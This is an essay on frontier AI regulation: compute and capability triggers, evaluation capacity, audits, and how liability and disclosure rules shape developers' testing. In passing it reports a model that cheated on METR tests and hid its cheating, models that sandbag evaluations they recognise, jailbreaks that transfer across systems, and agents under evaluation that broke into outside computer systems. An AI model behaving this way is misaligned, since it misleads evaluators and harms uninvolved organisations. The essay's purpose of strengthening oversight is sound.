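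One proposal is to match the burden of a rule to the quality of the measure that triggers it. A crude measure should trigger only light duties that officials can later lift, such as notification and testing. The test results should then determine which burdensome safeguards, if any, apply. Other regulators already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it begins a full ecological risk assessment. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly warns against using compute directly in high-stakes decisions.

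Heim and Koessler also argue that liability should not depend on compute. If a legislature combined the instruments this way, victims could still sue the developer of a dangerous model that fell below the compute threshold.

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that existing thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She points out that governments never justified their choice of 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Researchers are poor at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so nobody can tell whether a threshold is in the right place. She adds that the rules did not specify how to count operations, which leaves loopholes.

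She also cites small models that outperform much larger ones. Aya 23 8B, for instance, easily beats BLOOM 176B despite having 4.5% as many parameters. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a small model trained on far more text can use much more compute than its parameter count suggests.

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions imply. Hooker objects to treating compute as a measure of risk, but Heim and Koessler don't want regulators to use it that way either. They reply that she misdescribes the laws, which mostly use thresholds to trigger further scrutiny. The remaining question is whether compute is good enough to pick out the models worth testing. It can do this even if it ranks some models wrongly. For example, a threshold below the training compute of both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would have caught both, whichever used more. But a lower threshold also requires testing more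 harmless models.

Events since 2024 have supported Hooker's argument more than Heim and Koessler's. Hooker warned that training compute misses improvements made outside traditional training, and GPT-5 is a good example of improvement through post-training. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1%, but that advice no longer holds up well. They did foresee that pre-training might become less important, but expected any change to be gradual. Epoch AI also notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, while the compute used for the very largest models was growing about fivefold a year.

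Hooker's suggestion that thresholds covered almost nothing has held up less well. When she wrote, no deployed model met the American threshold of 10^26 operations and only a handful met the European threshold of 10^25. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 81 models above the American threshold and 165 above the European one by the end of 2028. Regulators may soon be unable to examine every model above the threshold.

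Few participants in this debate would abolish thresholds or rely on them alone. In a September 2026 survey of the arguments, Ansari concludes that thresholds are still useful for screening models but do not measure how people use a model after training. The evidence supports this limited role, provided legislators can revise the threshold and the method of counting compute.

### Why capability triggers are unsteady

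An alternative to a compute threshold is to start legal duties when a model reaches a set score on a test of dangerous or general capabilities. Such a score tracks risk more closely than compute does. But it is available only after training, and someone must test a model to find out whether the law requires testing it. The score must also be reliable enough to determine whether a legal duty applies.

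METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results. The model often cheated by exploiting flaws in the test instead of doing the task as intended. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that its cheating rate was the highest METR had recorded for any publicly tested model, and that it had extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done.

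| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 roughly level with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

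Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. The law would not cover Sol if METR counted cheating as failure, but would cover it if METR discarded the cheating or counted it as success. Choosing one method in advance would not remove the doubt, because the confidence intervals for the estimates that count cheating as failure or discard it both include 24 hours. The right method is also not obvious. A model that extracts a hidden answer has not done the programming task, but a regulator worried about hacking might want to know that it can find and exploit a flaw in a computer system.

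Measurement is also hardest for the most capable models. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more, so losing a few long tasks to cheating removes much of the relevant data. METR had less trouble with an earlier and weaker OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose time horizon it put at 162 minutes, in a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is less than five times the bottom. For Sol, the top was eight times the bottom when METR counted cheating as failure, and nearly 900 times when it discarded the attempts that involved cheating.

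Capability tests can inform decisions about safeguards, where evaluators can explain their doubts and officials can weigh other evidence. They are less suitable as an automatic trigger, because small scoring choices can determine whether a duty applies.

### Combining triggers

Because compute and capability scores fail in different ways, several proposals use more than one measure. A law covers more models if they have to meet only one of several conditions, and fewer if they have to meet them all. SB 1047 required models to exceed both a compute threshold and a cost threshold, which made its coverage narrower than that of either condition alone.

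Brundage and colleagues suggest several conditions, any one of which could trigger an audit. One would concern general capabilities and others particular dangers. This would help identify a model trained on specialised data that does badly on general tests but is dangerous in one field. They also mention letting technically expert regulators grant quick exemptions to reduce the burden on harmless models that happen to meet a condition. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* tentatively proposes keeping 10^26 operations of pre-training as one condition and adding another with a smaller compute threshold.

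Heim and Koessler would consider combining compute with capability tests, to identify the most capable models, or with user numbers, to identify the most widely used. User numbers are only available after release, so they can't trigger a test before it, but they could trigger a second one afterwards.

Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one set automatically at a percentile of the models released each year, and combine several measures into a risk index. A percentile keeps the share of models under scrutiny stable, but that share would be the same whether every new model was dangerous or none was. Developers also would not know before training where their models would rank that year.

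Mehta's formula for such an index multiplies a model's training compute by two scores from 0 to 1, one for its autonomy and one for its reach, meaning how many people and systems it could affect. A model trained with 10^26 operations, with an autonomy score of 0.5 and a reach score of 0.1, would rate 5 × 10^24. A model trained with a tenth of the compute but the highest scores on both would rate 10^25, or twice as much. Multiplication has a drawback, because a very powerful model would rate almost zero while its developer kept it isolated. Mehta therefore sets a minimum reach score for any model above a certain capability level, and allows a worrying test result to trigger tighter controls immediately, whatever the index.

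Someone still has to choose the scores in an index. Regulators can check a compute figure against records of chip use, but an autonomy score of 0.5 is a judgment that a developer could dispute. A first filter would probably be easier to enforce if it used a few simple conditions, any one of which would require notification.

### When testers are scarce

Widening the trigger raises coverage, but it can lower the detection rate if the same testers have to examine more models. Suppose that testers have 1,000 hours and divide them equally among the models they must test. Their chance of detecting a dangerous model is

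1 − e^(−hours per model/100)

so each extra hour helps less than the one before. A narrow trigger selects ten models and covers 60% of the dangerous ones. A wider trigger selects those ten and fifteen more, and covers 90%. All these figures are invented.

| | Hours per model | Detection rate | Coverage | Dangerous models caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow trigger, 1,000 hours | 100 | 63% | 60% | 38% |
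| Wider trigger, 1,000 hours | 40 | 33% | 90% | 30% |
| Wider trigger, 1,370 hours | 55 | 42% | 90% | 38% |

The wider trigger would cover more dangerous models, but evaluators would catch fewer of them unless the legislature also paid to increase testing hours by more than a third.

The loss comes from dividing the hours equally. The original ten models include 60% of the dangerous ones and the added fifteen include 30%, so each of the original ten is on average three times as likely to be dangerous. Testers who knew this would spend all 1,000 hours on the original ten and still catch 38%. They would have reason to test the others only after spending about 110 hours on each of the original ten, or 1,100 hours in total. A wider trigger can therefore do harm if the law requires the same evaluation for every model it covers, but not if the law requires only a report and lets testers choose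 which models to examine closely.

This is another reason to attach only light duties to crude measures, as Heim and Koessler recommend. Reports can cover many models cheaply and help testers decide which ones to focus on. But testers must base that decision on something better than compute, or they will neglect the small, dangerous models that the wider trigger was meant to catch.

The catch rates in the example depend on how much testing each model needs compared with how much is available, so multiplying all the hours by the same amount would not change the rates. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised organisations and government institutes that evaluate frontier AI safety probably have only a few hundred full-time staff in total. METR has about 21 to 50 employees, and the UK's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose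 AI asks for independent external evaluations only to the extent that developers can find qualified assessors.

A wider requirement would increase demand and attract more evaluators, but Brundage and colleagues warn that it could also encourage quick, low-quality audits. In the example, an hour of testing would then detect less, and 1,370 hours would no longer make up for the extra models.

### Checks that miss the same models

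Another response to unreliable tests is to add a second one. Suppose that a developer and an outside laboratory each test a dangerous model, and that each has a 30% chance of missing the danger. How much the second test helps depends on whether the two tend to fail together. If *r* is the correlation between their failures, the chance that both miss is

0.3² + *r* × 0.3 × 0.7

- If the tests fail independently, both miss 9% of dangerous models.
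- If the correlation is 0.5, both miss 19.5%.
- If they always fail together, both miss 30%, and the second test is redundant.

At a correlation of 0.5 between the two tests, the outside laboratory catches only 35% of the dangerous models that the developer missed, although it would catch 70% of dangerous models if it tested alone. A second test's independence can matter more than its quality. An independent second test that misses half of all dangerous models would leave only 15% undetected by either test, which is less than if the second test missed 30% but had a correlation of 0.5 with the first.

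Real evaluations can fail together for several reasons. One is that they often depend on the developer for information. OpenAI required its communications and legal teams to review and approve METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and METR did the work under a non-disclosure agreement. When METR's own measurements of Sol proved unreliable, it drew partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This doesn't show that OpenAI misled anyone. But if a developer's data are wrong, or if it supplies an unrepresentative version of a model, its own evaluation and METR's could both go wrong for the same reason.

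Evaluations triggered by a compute threshold also depend on developers reporting their compute accurately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on self-reported figures, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. A developer that understated its compute, accidentally or deliberately, could avoid both the notification requirement and the evaluation that follows.

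Outside evaluators may also hesitate to publish unfavorable findings. Brundage and colleagues note that developers take part voluntarily and largely control the terms, so evaluators who want access to the next model have a reason to soften their conclusions. Several evaluators that depend on the same company would all face that pressure.

Other shared weaknesses lie in the models. Mehta cites research showing that frontier models can recognise some evaluations and perform below their ability on them (sandbagging). A second team that gives the model similar tests is likely to get the same misleadingly low scores. The research shows that sandbagging is possible, but not how often it happens in official evaluations. Mehta also warns that a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, may work on similar systems from several companies. One missed weakness could then affect many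 models.

The formula for two tests also applies to triggers. If a model is evaluated when it meets either a compute threshold or a capability trigger, and each misses 40% of dangerous models, together they miss 16% if their failures are independent and 28% if the correlation is 0.5. Specialised biological models might escape both, so a trigger aimed at biological danger would probably add more than another general one.

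### What independent audits would change

Independent auditors could reduce dependence on developers' own accounts. Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors secure access to training processes, records of how a company allocates its compute, and the internal workings of its models, and letting them interview staff. An auditor could then check a reported compute figure, confirm that the developer released the version it tested, and look for results the developer left out.

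One proposal sets out four levels of assurance. The first, recommended as a baseline, corresponds to the best current practice. The second, a near-term goal for the leading companies, uses more confidential information and relies less on what companies say. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

Access also affects how much an hour of testing is worth. In Mehta's proposal, an hour counts in full if the tester can examine the model's weights and internal workings, but as 0.2 of an hour if the tester can only send it questions. These values are placeholders rather than measurements. If they were right, and the detection formula in the capacity example used the adjusted hours, 100 hours of outside testing on each of ten models would count as 20 hours per model. The detection rate would fall from 63%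 to 18%, and the share of dangerous models caught from 38% to 11%. Better access could therefore improve detection more than a large increase in staff.

Cloud companies could help auditors check how much compute developers use. Ansari reports that these companies already collect much of the data auditors would need, because they use it for billing, and that software has identified AI training jobs with 95% accuracy. That result comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested how well the software detects disguised training runs. Each cloud company also has records only of its own machines, so a developer that used several providers or its own data centre would be harder to check.

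Audits can introduce a shared weakness if companies choose and pay their auditors. Brundage and colleagues compare this with financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, when competition for clients encouraged auditors to approve what they should have questioned. Insurers or a fund run by a regulator could pay instead, but there is little evidence on how well this works, and Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular arrangement.

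A model might behave differently under test, even if the auditor is honest and has full access. Brundage and colleagues also recommend monitoring the model in ordinary use, which would provide a different kind of evidence, though some of it would arrive only after release. Audits of a whole company could also cover models below the threshold, including those it uses only internally. But if the duty to hire an auditor depends on compute, a company whose models all fall below the threshold would not have to hire one.

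## How liability changes what developers test and disclose

Even when the law requires certain tests, a developer decides how hard to look for other dangers and whom to tell about them. Liability influences these decisions in opposite ways. A developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to find a danger early, while it can still fix the model. But if courts treat a developer more severely because it knew of a danger, it may prefer not to look.

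### A worked example of testing

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer has built a model with a 10% chance of being dangerous. A dangerous model causes $2 billion of harm if it is released without a fix. Victims sue and win half the time, but the developer can pay no more than its $1 billion in assets, so it expects to pay $500 million if it releases a dangerous model. A test that always shows whether the model is dangerous costs $5 million, and a fix costs $40 million.

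Doing nothing leaves expected harm of 200. Fixing the model without testing it costs 40. The best course is to test the model and fix it only if it is dangerous, which costs 5 for the test plus an expected 4 (10% of 40) for the fix, or 9 in total. Whether the developer does this depends on the rule it faces.

| Legal rule | What the developer does | Expected cost to the developer | Expected cost to society |
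|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Tests, and fixes a dangerous model | 9 | 9 |
| Strict liability and a required test | Tests, and fixes a dangerous model | 9 | 9 |
| Liability only for known dangers | Does not test | 0 | 200 |
| Liability only for known dangers, and a required test | Tests, and fixes a dangerous model | 9 | 9 |
| A required test, with immunity for having tested | Tests, but does not fix | 5 | 205 |

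Under strict liability, a developer that does nothing expects to pay 10% of 500, or 50. Testing is much cheaper, so the developer tests even though it expects to pay for only a quarter of the harm it causes. A legal duty to test is therefore redundant in this case.

A developer that is liable only for dangers it knew about has a reason not to test, since testing would cost 5 and might oblige it to spend another 40 on a fix. Under this rule, requiring the test is worth 191 to society, because a developer that finds a danger would rather pay 40 to fix it than 500 in damages. If testing gives the developer immunity, it no longer has that reason to pay for the fix. It pays for the test, learns that the model is dangerous and releases it anyway, so society is worse off by the cost of the test.

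A rule that excuses all ignorance is an extreme case. A court applying negligence can also ask what the developer should have known. If the court treats skipping the test as careless, the developer again expects to pay 50 for skipping it, so it runs the test. Carelessness is hard for victims to prove while evaluation practice is unsettled, but a statute that names the test would make it easier.

The economic theory behind the strict liability result dates back to at least 1992, when *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) showed that strict liability leads people who might cause harm to acquire the socially optimal amount of information about it. A developer that pays for all the harm it does has to weigh the full harm a test could prevent against the cost of the test. If it expects to pay for only part of the harm, it can make the wrong decision about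 whether to test.

### When the threat of a lawsuit is weak

In the example, the developer fixes a model it knows to be dangerous if it expects to pay more than 40 in damages for releasing it. It needs a stronger threat before it will test voluntarily, because it has to pay for the test whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous. Let *π* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *t* the cost of the test, *F* the cost of the fix and *D* the damages the developer expects to pay for releasing a dangerous model. The developer tests voluntarily if

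*t* + *πF* < *πD*, or *D* > *F* + *t*/*π*

which here means expected damages above 90. A required test therefore adds something to strict liability only when expected damages are between 40 and 90.

| Damages the developer expects for a dangerous release | Strict liability alone | With a required test | With a required test and power to block release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Between 40 and 90 | 200 | 9 | 9 |
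| Below 40 | 200 | 205 | 9 |

The table gives the expected cost to society. For a developer with assets of 1,000, the middle row applies if victims would sue successfully between 4% and 9% of the time. Below 4%, the developer runs the required test and ignores the result, so someone has to be able to stop the release until the developer fixes the model. The last column assumes that the model is worth more than 40 to the developer, because the developer would abandon it if it were worth less.

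Liability also affects the quality of the test. A developer that must run a test, but is liable only for dangers it finds, pays least if the test finds nothing. A useless test costs it 5, while a perfect one costs it 9 on average because it may reveal a danger that needs fixing. Under strict liability with expected damages of 500, the developer prefers the perfect test, because a useless one would leave it choosing between paying 40 for a fix the model probably does not need and taking a 10% chance of paying 500. A regulator that relies on liability for known dangers therefore has to check both whether developers test and how good their tests are.

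A developer that can fix a danger may still test for it, even if the law treats developers that knew of a danger more harshly. Suppose that under strict liability the test records raised the victims' chance of winning from 50% to 90%. The developer would still test, because it would pay 40 to fix a danger it found rather than face expected damages of either 500 or 900. Harsher treatment discourages testing when the developer can no longer act on the results. If it has already published the model's weights, for example, it cannot recall the copies people have kept. A test would then cost 5 and have a one-in-ten chance of producing evidence that raised expected damages by 400, adding 45 to the developer's expected losses. The developer would therefore have a financial reason not to test, even though a warning might have let a water utility protect itself.

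### Disclosure and the incentive to look

A duty to disclose could complement liability by making developers share the risks they find, but it can also reduce how much they find out. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2012) studied firms that can investigate the risks of their products, starting with firms that are not liable for harm. For any given amount of knowledge, mandatory disclosure is better because consumers value the information. But firms acquire more information when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep bad news to themselves. This effect can be large enough to make voluntary disclosure better for society.

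A developer that must publish whatever it finds could decide not to test. Suppose half of all products are risky, and buyers would pay $100 for a product they knew to be safe, $60 for one they knew to be risky and $80 for one that nobody had tested. A test would lead to a price of $100 or $60, which averages $80. The developer would earn no more on average than it would without the test, so it wouldn't pay for one.

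If a developer may withhold test results, it can sell a safe product for $100 and a risky one for $80, the same price as an untested product. Testing raises its average price to $90, so it would pay up to $10 for a test. As more developers test, buyers grow suspicious of products without published results, and the price of those products falls towards $60. This strengthens the incentive to test, because untested products sell at that lower price. If every developer tests, buyers can infer that any product without published results is risky, so they learn as much about tested products as they would under a duty to disclose.

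Polinsky and Shavell obtain the same result when firms are liable for negligence. Under strict liability, they find that mandatory and voluntary disclosure are equivalent, because information about risk is irrelevant to consumers. A buyer who expects full compensation has no reason to pay less for a riskier product.

This equivalence probably doesn't carry over to catastrophic AI risks. Buyers would still care about danger if the developer couldn't pay for the harm, and many likely victims are not buyers. The households that lose their water supply in the earlier example never chose the model, so its price would not reflect the danger to them under either disclosure rule. Developers can therefore expect less reward from customers for proving that their models would not harm strangers.

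Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that when disclosure is voluntary, people have an excessive incentive to acquire information before a sale, and that it is desirable to require sellers to disclose what they know. In both this argument and the previous one, the option to stay silent encourages sellers to investigate, and the disagreement is over whether the additional knowledge is worth its cost. Shavell distinguishes information that only reveals a product's value in advance from information that can raise it. In the price example, a test that only sorted products into safe and risky might waste money, but a test that led a developer to remove a dangerous ability could be worth far more than the developer earned from it.

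The main drawback of mandatory disclosure is that developers can avoid reporting bad results by not testing. Requiring the tests removes this drawback. Executive Order 14110 at first required companies to report red-team results but not to do any red-teaming. That may have discouraged testing, though probably less than in Polinsky and Shavell's model, because the companies reported to the government and not to their customers.

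### Testing with liability, or testing with approval

Policy must make developers act on the results of their tests. To do this, the economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles first recommended combining required testing with liability, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised January 2024). In a May 2026 preprint with the same title, they recommended combining required testing with regulatory approval instead.

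In the 2023 model, a single developer chooses how far its algorithm departs from existing ones. A more novel algorithm is more useful, but its harm to outsiders is more uncertain. In the first of two periods, the developer can release the algorithm to everyone or beta test it on a small group, which reveals the harm exactly. In the second period, the developer releases the algorithm or withdraws it.

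The developer suffers from the algorithm as any one household would, but ignores the harm to the other *N* households. If *u* measures the algorithm's benefit and *φ*² its harm, the developer releases a tested algorithm when

*φ*² ≤ *u*

whereas society would want it released only when

*φ*² ≤ *u*/(*N* + 1)

With 99 households, the developer would tolerate a hundred times as much harm as society would. Unlimited liability closes this gap completely because the developer must pay for the harm to everyone else. It also leads the developer to choose the right level of novelty and to test when it should.

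Guerreiro and colleagues then limit the developer's liability to its revenue. An invented example shows how this limit can remove the incentive to test. Suppose an algorithm would earn its developer 100 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 2,000. If the developer releases it untested, it has a 10% chance of losing its 100 in revenue, so its expected profit is 90. Testing would not increase that profit, because the developer would still earn 100 nine times out of ten and would lose sales while it tested. The developer therefore releases the algorithm untested.

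If the law requires the test, a developer can no longer gamble on releasing an untested algorithm. A developer that knows its algorithm is harmful gains nothing by releasing it, because it would have to hand over all its revenue. Limited liability is then enough to produce the right decision. Required testing is wasteful when an algorithm is so predictable that society would want it released at once, but the economists consider this a small drawback because testing usually takes up only a small part of an algorithm's life.

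This result holds only if victims win every case. If they won only half, the developer in the example would expect to keep 50 of its 100 in revenue from an algorithm it knew to be harmful, and would release it. The same problem arises in the testing example when expected damages fall below the cost of the fix.

In the 2023 model, regulatory approval alone was not enough, because the developer also chose what to build. A regulator could refuse the worst algorithms, but the ones it approved could still do some harm. The developer ignored most of that harm and so chose too much novelty. With testing and the withdrawal of bad algorithms, however, it might even be best for society to have more novel algorithms than an unregulated developer would build.

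The 2026 version changes three assumptions. It takes the algorithm as given, allows some uncertainty to remain after a test, and assumes that developers and society honestly disagree about the risk, with developers more optimistic. As evidence of such disagreement, Guerreiro and colleagues cite the leading researchers Geoffrey Hinton, who resigned from Google to speak openly about AI's dangers, and Yann LeCun, who has dismissed such concerns as overblown.

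Optimism weakens liability even when the developer can pay, because a developer that expects little harm also expects to pay little in damages. In the testing example, society puts the chance of danger at 10%. If the developer puts it at 1%, it expects to pay 5 in damages if it does nothing and 5.4 if it tests and fixes, so it skips the test. Strict liability then costs society 200, even though the developer is hiding nothing and acting in good faith.

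If a perfect test settled the disagreement between the regulator and the developer over whether a model is dangerous, liability could then be enough to get a dangerous model fixed. A less conclusive test would leave them disagreeing. Suppose a required test produces a worrying result, and the regulator then puts the chance of danger at 50% while the developer puts it at 5%. The developer expects to pay 5% of 500, or 25, so it won't spend 40 on a fix, even though the regulator expects 1,000 of harm. Here, only someone with the power to refuse release can get the model fixed.

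One alternative is to charge the developer in advance for the harm society expects. The 2026 paper finds that such a tax could work if the regulator knew each developer's beliefs and could charge optimistic developers more. But those beliefs are private, and every developer would claim to be pessimistic to lower its tax. A single tax rate can stop harmful releases in the second period by taking all the revenue, which amounts to a ban. In the first period, the rate has to be set for the average developer, so it generally leads individual developers to run tests of the wrong size.

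Under testing with approval, the regulator limits how many people may use the algorithm during the test, then uses the results to decide whether to allow full release or order withdrawal. Every developer in the model wants at least as many users as the regulator would allow, so the same limit works for all of them and the regulator does not need to know what any of them believes. The policy also works when liability is limited, whereas damages for actual harm do not, even after a test, because some uncertainty remains and the developer can still gamble on it.

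The 2026 result depends on strong assumptions:

- There is one developer, so no rival can gain by releasing first.
- Everyone sees the test results. In practice, as the previous section described, regulators often depend on what the developer supplies.
- The model judges outcomes by the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator is too pessimistic, approval will keep useful models off the market, and the model will count this as a success.
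- The developer can withdraw the algorithm after release. If it cannot, as with published weights, testing through a limited release loses its purpose, and the regulator can only permit the release or forbid it.

The economists also acknowledge that powerful firms may shape regulation in their own interest. They think liability works well when developers know much more than regulators but largely agree with them about the risk. Testing and approval are more attractive when the two disagree widely, harm is hard to trace or developers cannot pay for it.

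The later paper finds that approval is enough, but only after assuming that the algorithm already exists, so it does not answer the earlier paper's objection to approval. A developer deciding what to build next might still choose something too risky if it faced no liability for harm caused by an approved model. This suggests using approval to govern release and liability to influence what developers build. Neither version of the paper tests that combination when there is disagreement about risk, so the idea that it would work remains a reasonable guess.

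Some developers have limited releases without being legally required to. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model intended to learn about risks before wider use. Guerreiro and colleagues cite it as an example of the voluntary beta testing their model predicts, and say that many people found the idea implausible when they first presented the paper. Their model also predicts that developers will move from beta testing to full release sooner than is best for society.

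### When an evaluation causes the harm

Testing an algorithm can hurt people. In the 2026 model, everyone bears some harm from the algorithm during the test, and the harm grows with the number of users. The right number of users depends on the ratio of the expected benefit of the information to the expected net harm of exposing one more person. Developers overestimate this ratio because they are optimistic and ignore most of the harm, so they test on too many people. If the chance of learning something rises with the square root of the number of users, the number a developer chooses rises with the square of the ratio. A developer that puts the ratio at twice its true value would then expose four times as many people as it should.

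In several cases in 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' computer systems. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations from July 23 and has since lifted the halt. The evaluations tested whether models could carry out attacks, so the ability being tested also made mistakes in the test setup dangerous.

A duty to test does not by itself determine who pays if a required test causes harm. The economic case for holding the developer liable is strong. Suppose, in the units of the testing example, that a required test carries 10 of expected harm to outsiders, and that spending 3 on better isolation would reduce this to 1. If the law excuses harm from required tests, the developer saves the 3, and society ends up 6 worse off. If the developer must pay for the harm, it buys the isolation. Liability gives the developer a reason to run the test carefully,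 and it cannot discourage the developer from running the test because the statute already requires it.

Voluntary testing is easier to discourage, but liability for test accidents would not necessarily stop it. A developer that tested because of strict liability would face a total cost of 13 instead of 9, still well below the 40 it would cost to fix the model without testing. If test accidents were likely enough to add more than 31 to the original 9, the developer would fix every model without testing, which would also be cheaper for society.

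When an outside evaluator runs a test, it is less obvious who should be liable for any harm the test causes. The developer usually knows the model better and has far more money. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may face liability out of proportion to their fees and refuse work on the highest-risk systems, where independent assessment is most useful. It would therefore make sense for the developer to pay for harm from a properly run test, and for the evaluator to pay if it departed from the agreed method, for instance by connecting an isolated system to the internet.

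When the law prescribes in detail how developers must run a test, it is less clear who should compensate people harmed by the test. If a developer could have made the test safer only by breaking the law, the argument for the state compensating victims is stronger. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by specifying what a test must find out and leaving its design to the people who run it.

Testing rules also need to allow for a halt in testing like Anthropic's. A rigid duty to test would force a developer that considered a test unsafe to either run it or break the law. The law could let the developer postpone the test, as long as it also postponed the release. Without that condition, a developer could use an accident in testing as a reason to release a model untested.

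### Protecting testers and safety reports

People who look for dangers in someone else's model face legal risks. If an auditor publishes an unfavourable finding in good faith and the company's share price falls, the company might sue. An independent researcher who tests a model's safeguards may violate terms of service that developers write to deter criminals. Brundage and colleagues note that researchers fear losing their accounts as well as being sued, so protecting them only from lawsuits would not be enough.

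One proposed remedy is a safe harbour, which would protect testers from liability if they follow disclosed rules, report flaws responsibly, and avoid taking or misusing sensitive information. If a dispute arose, testers would have to show that they had met these conditions. Developers could offer much of this protection before any legislature acts by publishing permission to test, setting up channels for reporting flaws, and promising not to retaliate. Computer security companies already have similar policies. But a developer can waive only its own claims, so a hospital whose systems failed during a test could still sue.

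Confidential safety reports raise a different problem, because the person who needs protection may work for the developer that caused the danger. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI insurance, recommends treating incidents according to their severity. Companies would have to disclose severe incidents, as American securities rules require for cyberattacks. For voluntary reports, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would run an anonymised database modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System.

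| Who needs protection | Main fear | Proposed protection | What victims could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Lawsuits over findings, or damages far above their fees | Conditional safe harbour | The auditor as a defendant |
| Good-faith researchers | Lawsuits and account suspension | Conditional safe harbour, or permission from the developer | Little, if the conditions exclude harmful conduct |
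| People who report incidents | Use of the report against them or their employer | Anonymity for voluntary reports | Evidence of what the developer knew |

Protecting auditors from liability creates the most direct risk of a gap, because victims may have nobody to sue if the auditor is immune and the developer can say that it relied on the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want any safe harbour to avoid this, which in practice means that the developer must remain liable. They also propose a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work. This would preserve some incentive for auditors to be careful, but it would not compensate victims.

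Legal protection is easier to justify for researchers. They rarely have enough money to compensate victims of a disaster, so victims lose little if researchers are shielded from liability, while fear of suspension can prevent tests that nobody else would run. The protection still needs conditions, because a criminal could otherwise claim that an attack was research.

The case for confidential reports depends on how much they conceal. In the testing example, suppose that the law requires a test and makes the developer liable only for dangers it knows about. If the developer could keep its test results out of court by filing them in a confidential database, victims could no longer prove that it knew of the danger, and it would have no reason to fix the model. The cost to society would be 205, the same as when testing brings immunity.

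A narrower rule could keep the report out of court but let victims prove the same facts from the developer's records or employees' testimony. The developer would still fix a dangerous model as long as victims had more than a 4% chance of winning, compared with 50% before. Some secrecy is therefore workable, provided it covers only the report and not what the developer knew.

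## Compliance as a defence, as evidence and as a bar to lawsuits

A developer that has met a safety standard will say so if victims sue. The court might then dismiss the case, weigh the developer's compliance alongside other evidence, or ignore it. The rule the court follows affects developers long before any accident, because it determines whether they gain anything by doing more than the standard requires.

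### Four links between a standard and a lawsuit

A legislature can connect a safety standard to liability in four main ways:

- A full compliance defence frees a developer from liability if it met the standard, even if a careful developer would have done more.
- Compliance can count as evidence of care, which a court weighs with everything else it knows about the developer's conduct.
- A breach of the standard can create a presumption of fault or defect. Victims who show that the developer broke the rule need not also prove that it was careless or that its product was defective, though the developer can try to prove the opposite.
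- Pre-emption displaces one level of government's law with a higher level's. It can remove a state's safety rules, its liability law or both, and it may protect even a developer that broke the federal rule.

The comparison below uses the most dangerous firm in Shavell's example. The firm has $80,000 in assets, an accident would cost $100,000, and it faces a 90% chance of being sued. The standard requires it to spend $70 on care. The table shows how much the firm would save in expected damages by spending one dollar more than that, and how much it would end up spending on care.

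| Link to liability | Saving from one more dollar of care | Total care | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No link: victims can sue as usual | $6.25 | $89 | $14 |
| Compliance is evidence that halves the victims' chance of winning | $3.12 | $82 | $28 |
| Compliance is a full defence | $0 | $70 | $91 |
| Breach creates a presumption of fault | $6.25 | $89 | $14 |
| Pre-emption bars all suits, and a regulator enforces the standard | $0 | $70 | $91 |

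An evidence rule can work as a full defence in practice. If compliance cut the victims' chance of winning below about 14%, the firm would spend only $70. But the table applies the same discount to every firm that complies. If a court also considers what the firm did beyond the standard, the firm has another reason to do more, because extra care then improves its chances in court as well as making an accident less likely.

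A presumption based on breach gives firms a stronger reason to reach the standard, which matters when inspection is weak, but it doesn't change the reward for exceeding it. Suppose nobody inspects the firm, and victims win only 2% of the time because they cannot prove what it did. The firm would spend about $51 and leave $625 of expected harm. If breaking the $70 standard raised the victims' chance of winning to 90%, the firm would spend $70, and expected harm would fall to $91. It would spend no more than that, because victims of a firm that complies would still win only 2% of the time.

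### Adding a shield to a low standard

A full defence saves the firm in the table about $29, because the firm spends $19 less on care and expects to pay $10 less in damages. Expected harm rises by $77, because the $70 standard was meant to work alongside lawsuits.

A legislature that wants to shield firms from liability should therefore raise the standard at the same time. Under $86.12, the best standard without liability, this firm would still cause $18 of expected harm, not much more than the original $14, but some of the care taken by safer firms would be wasted.

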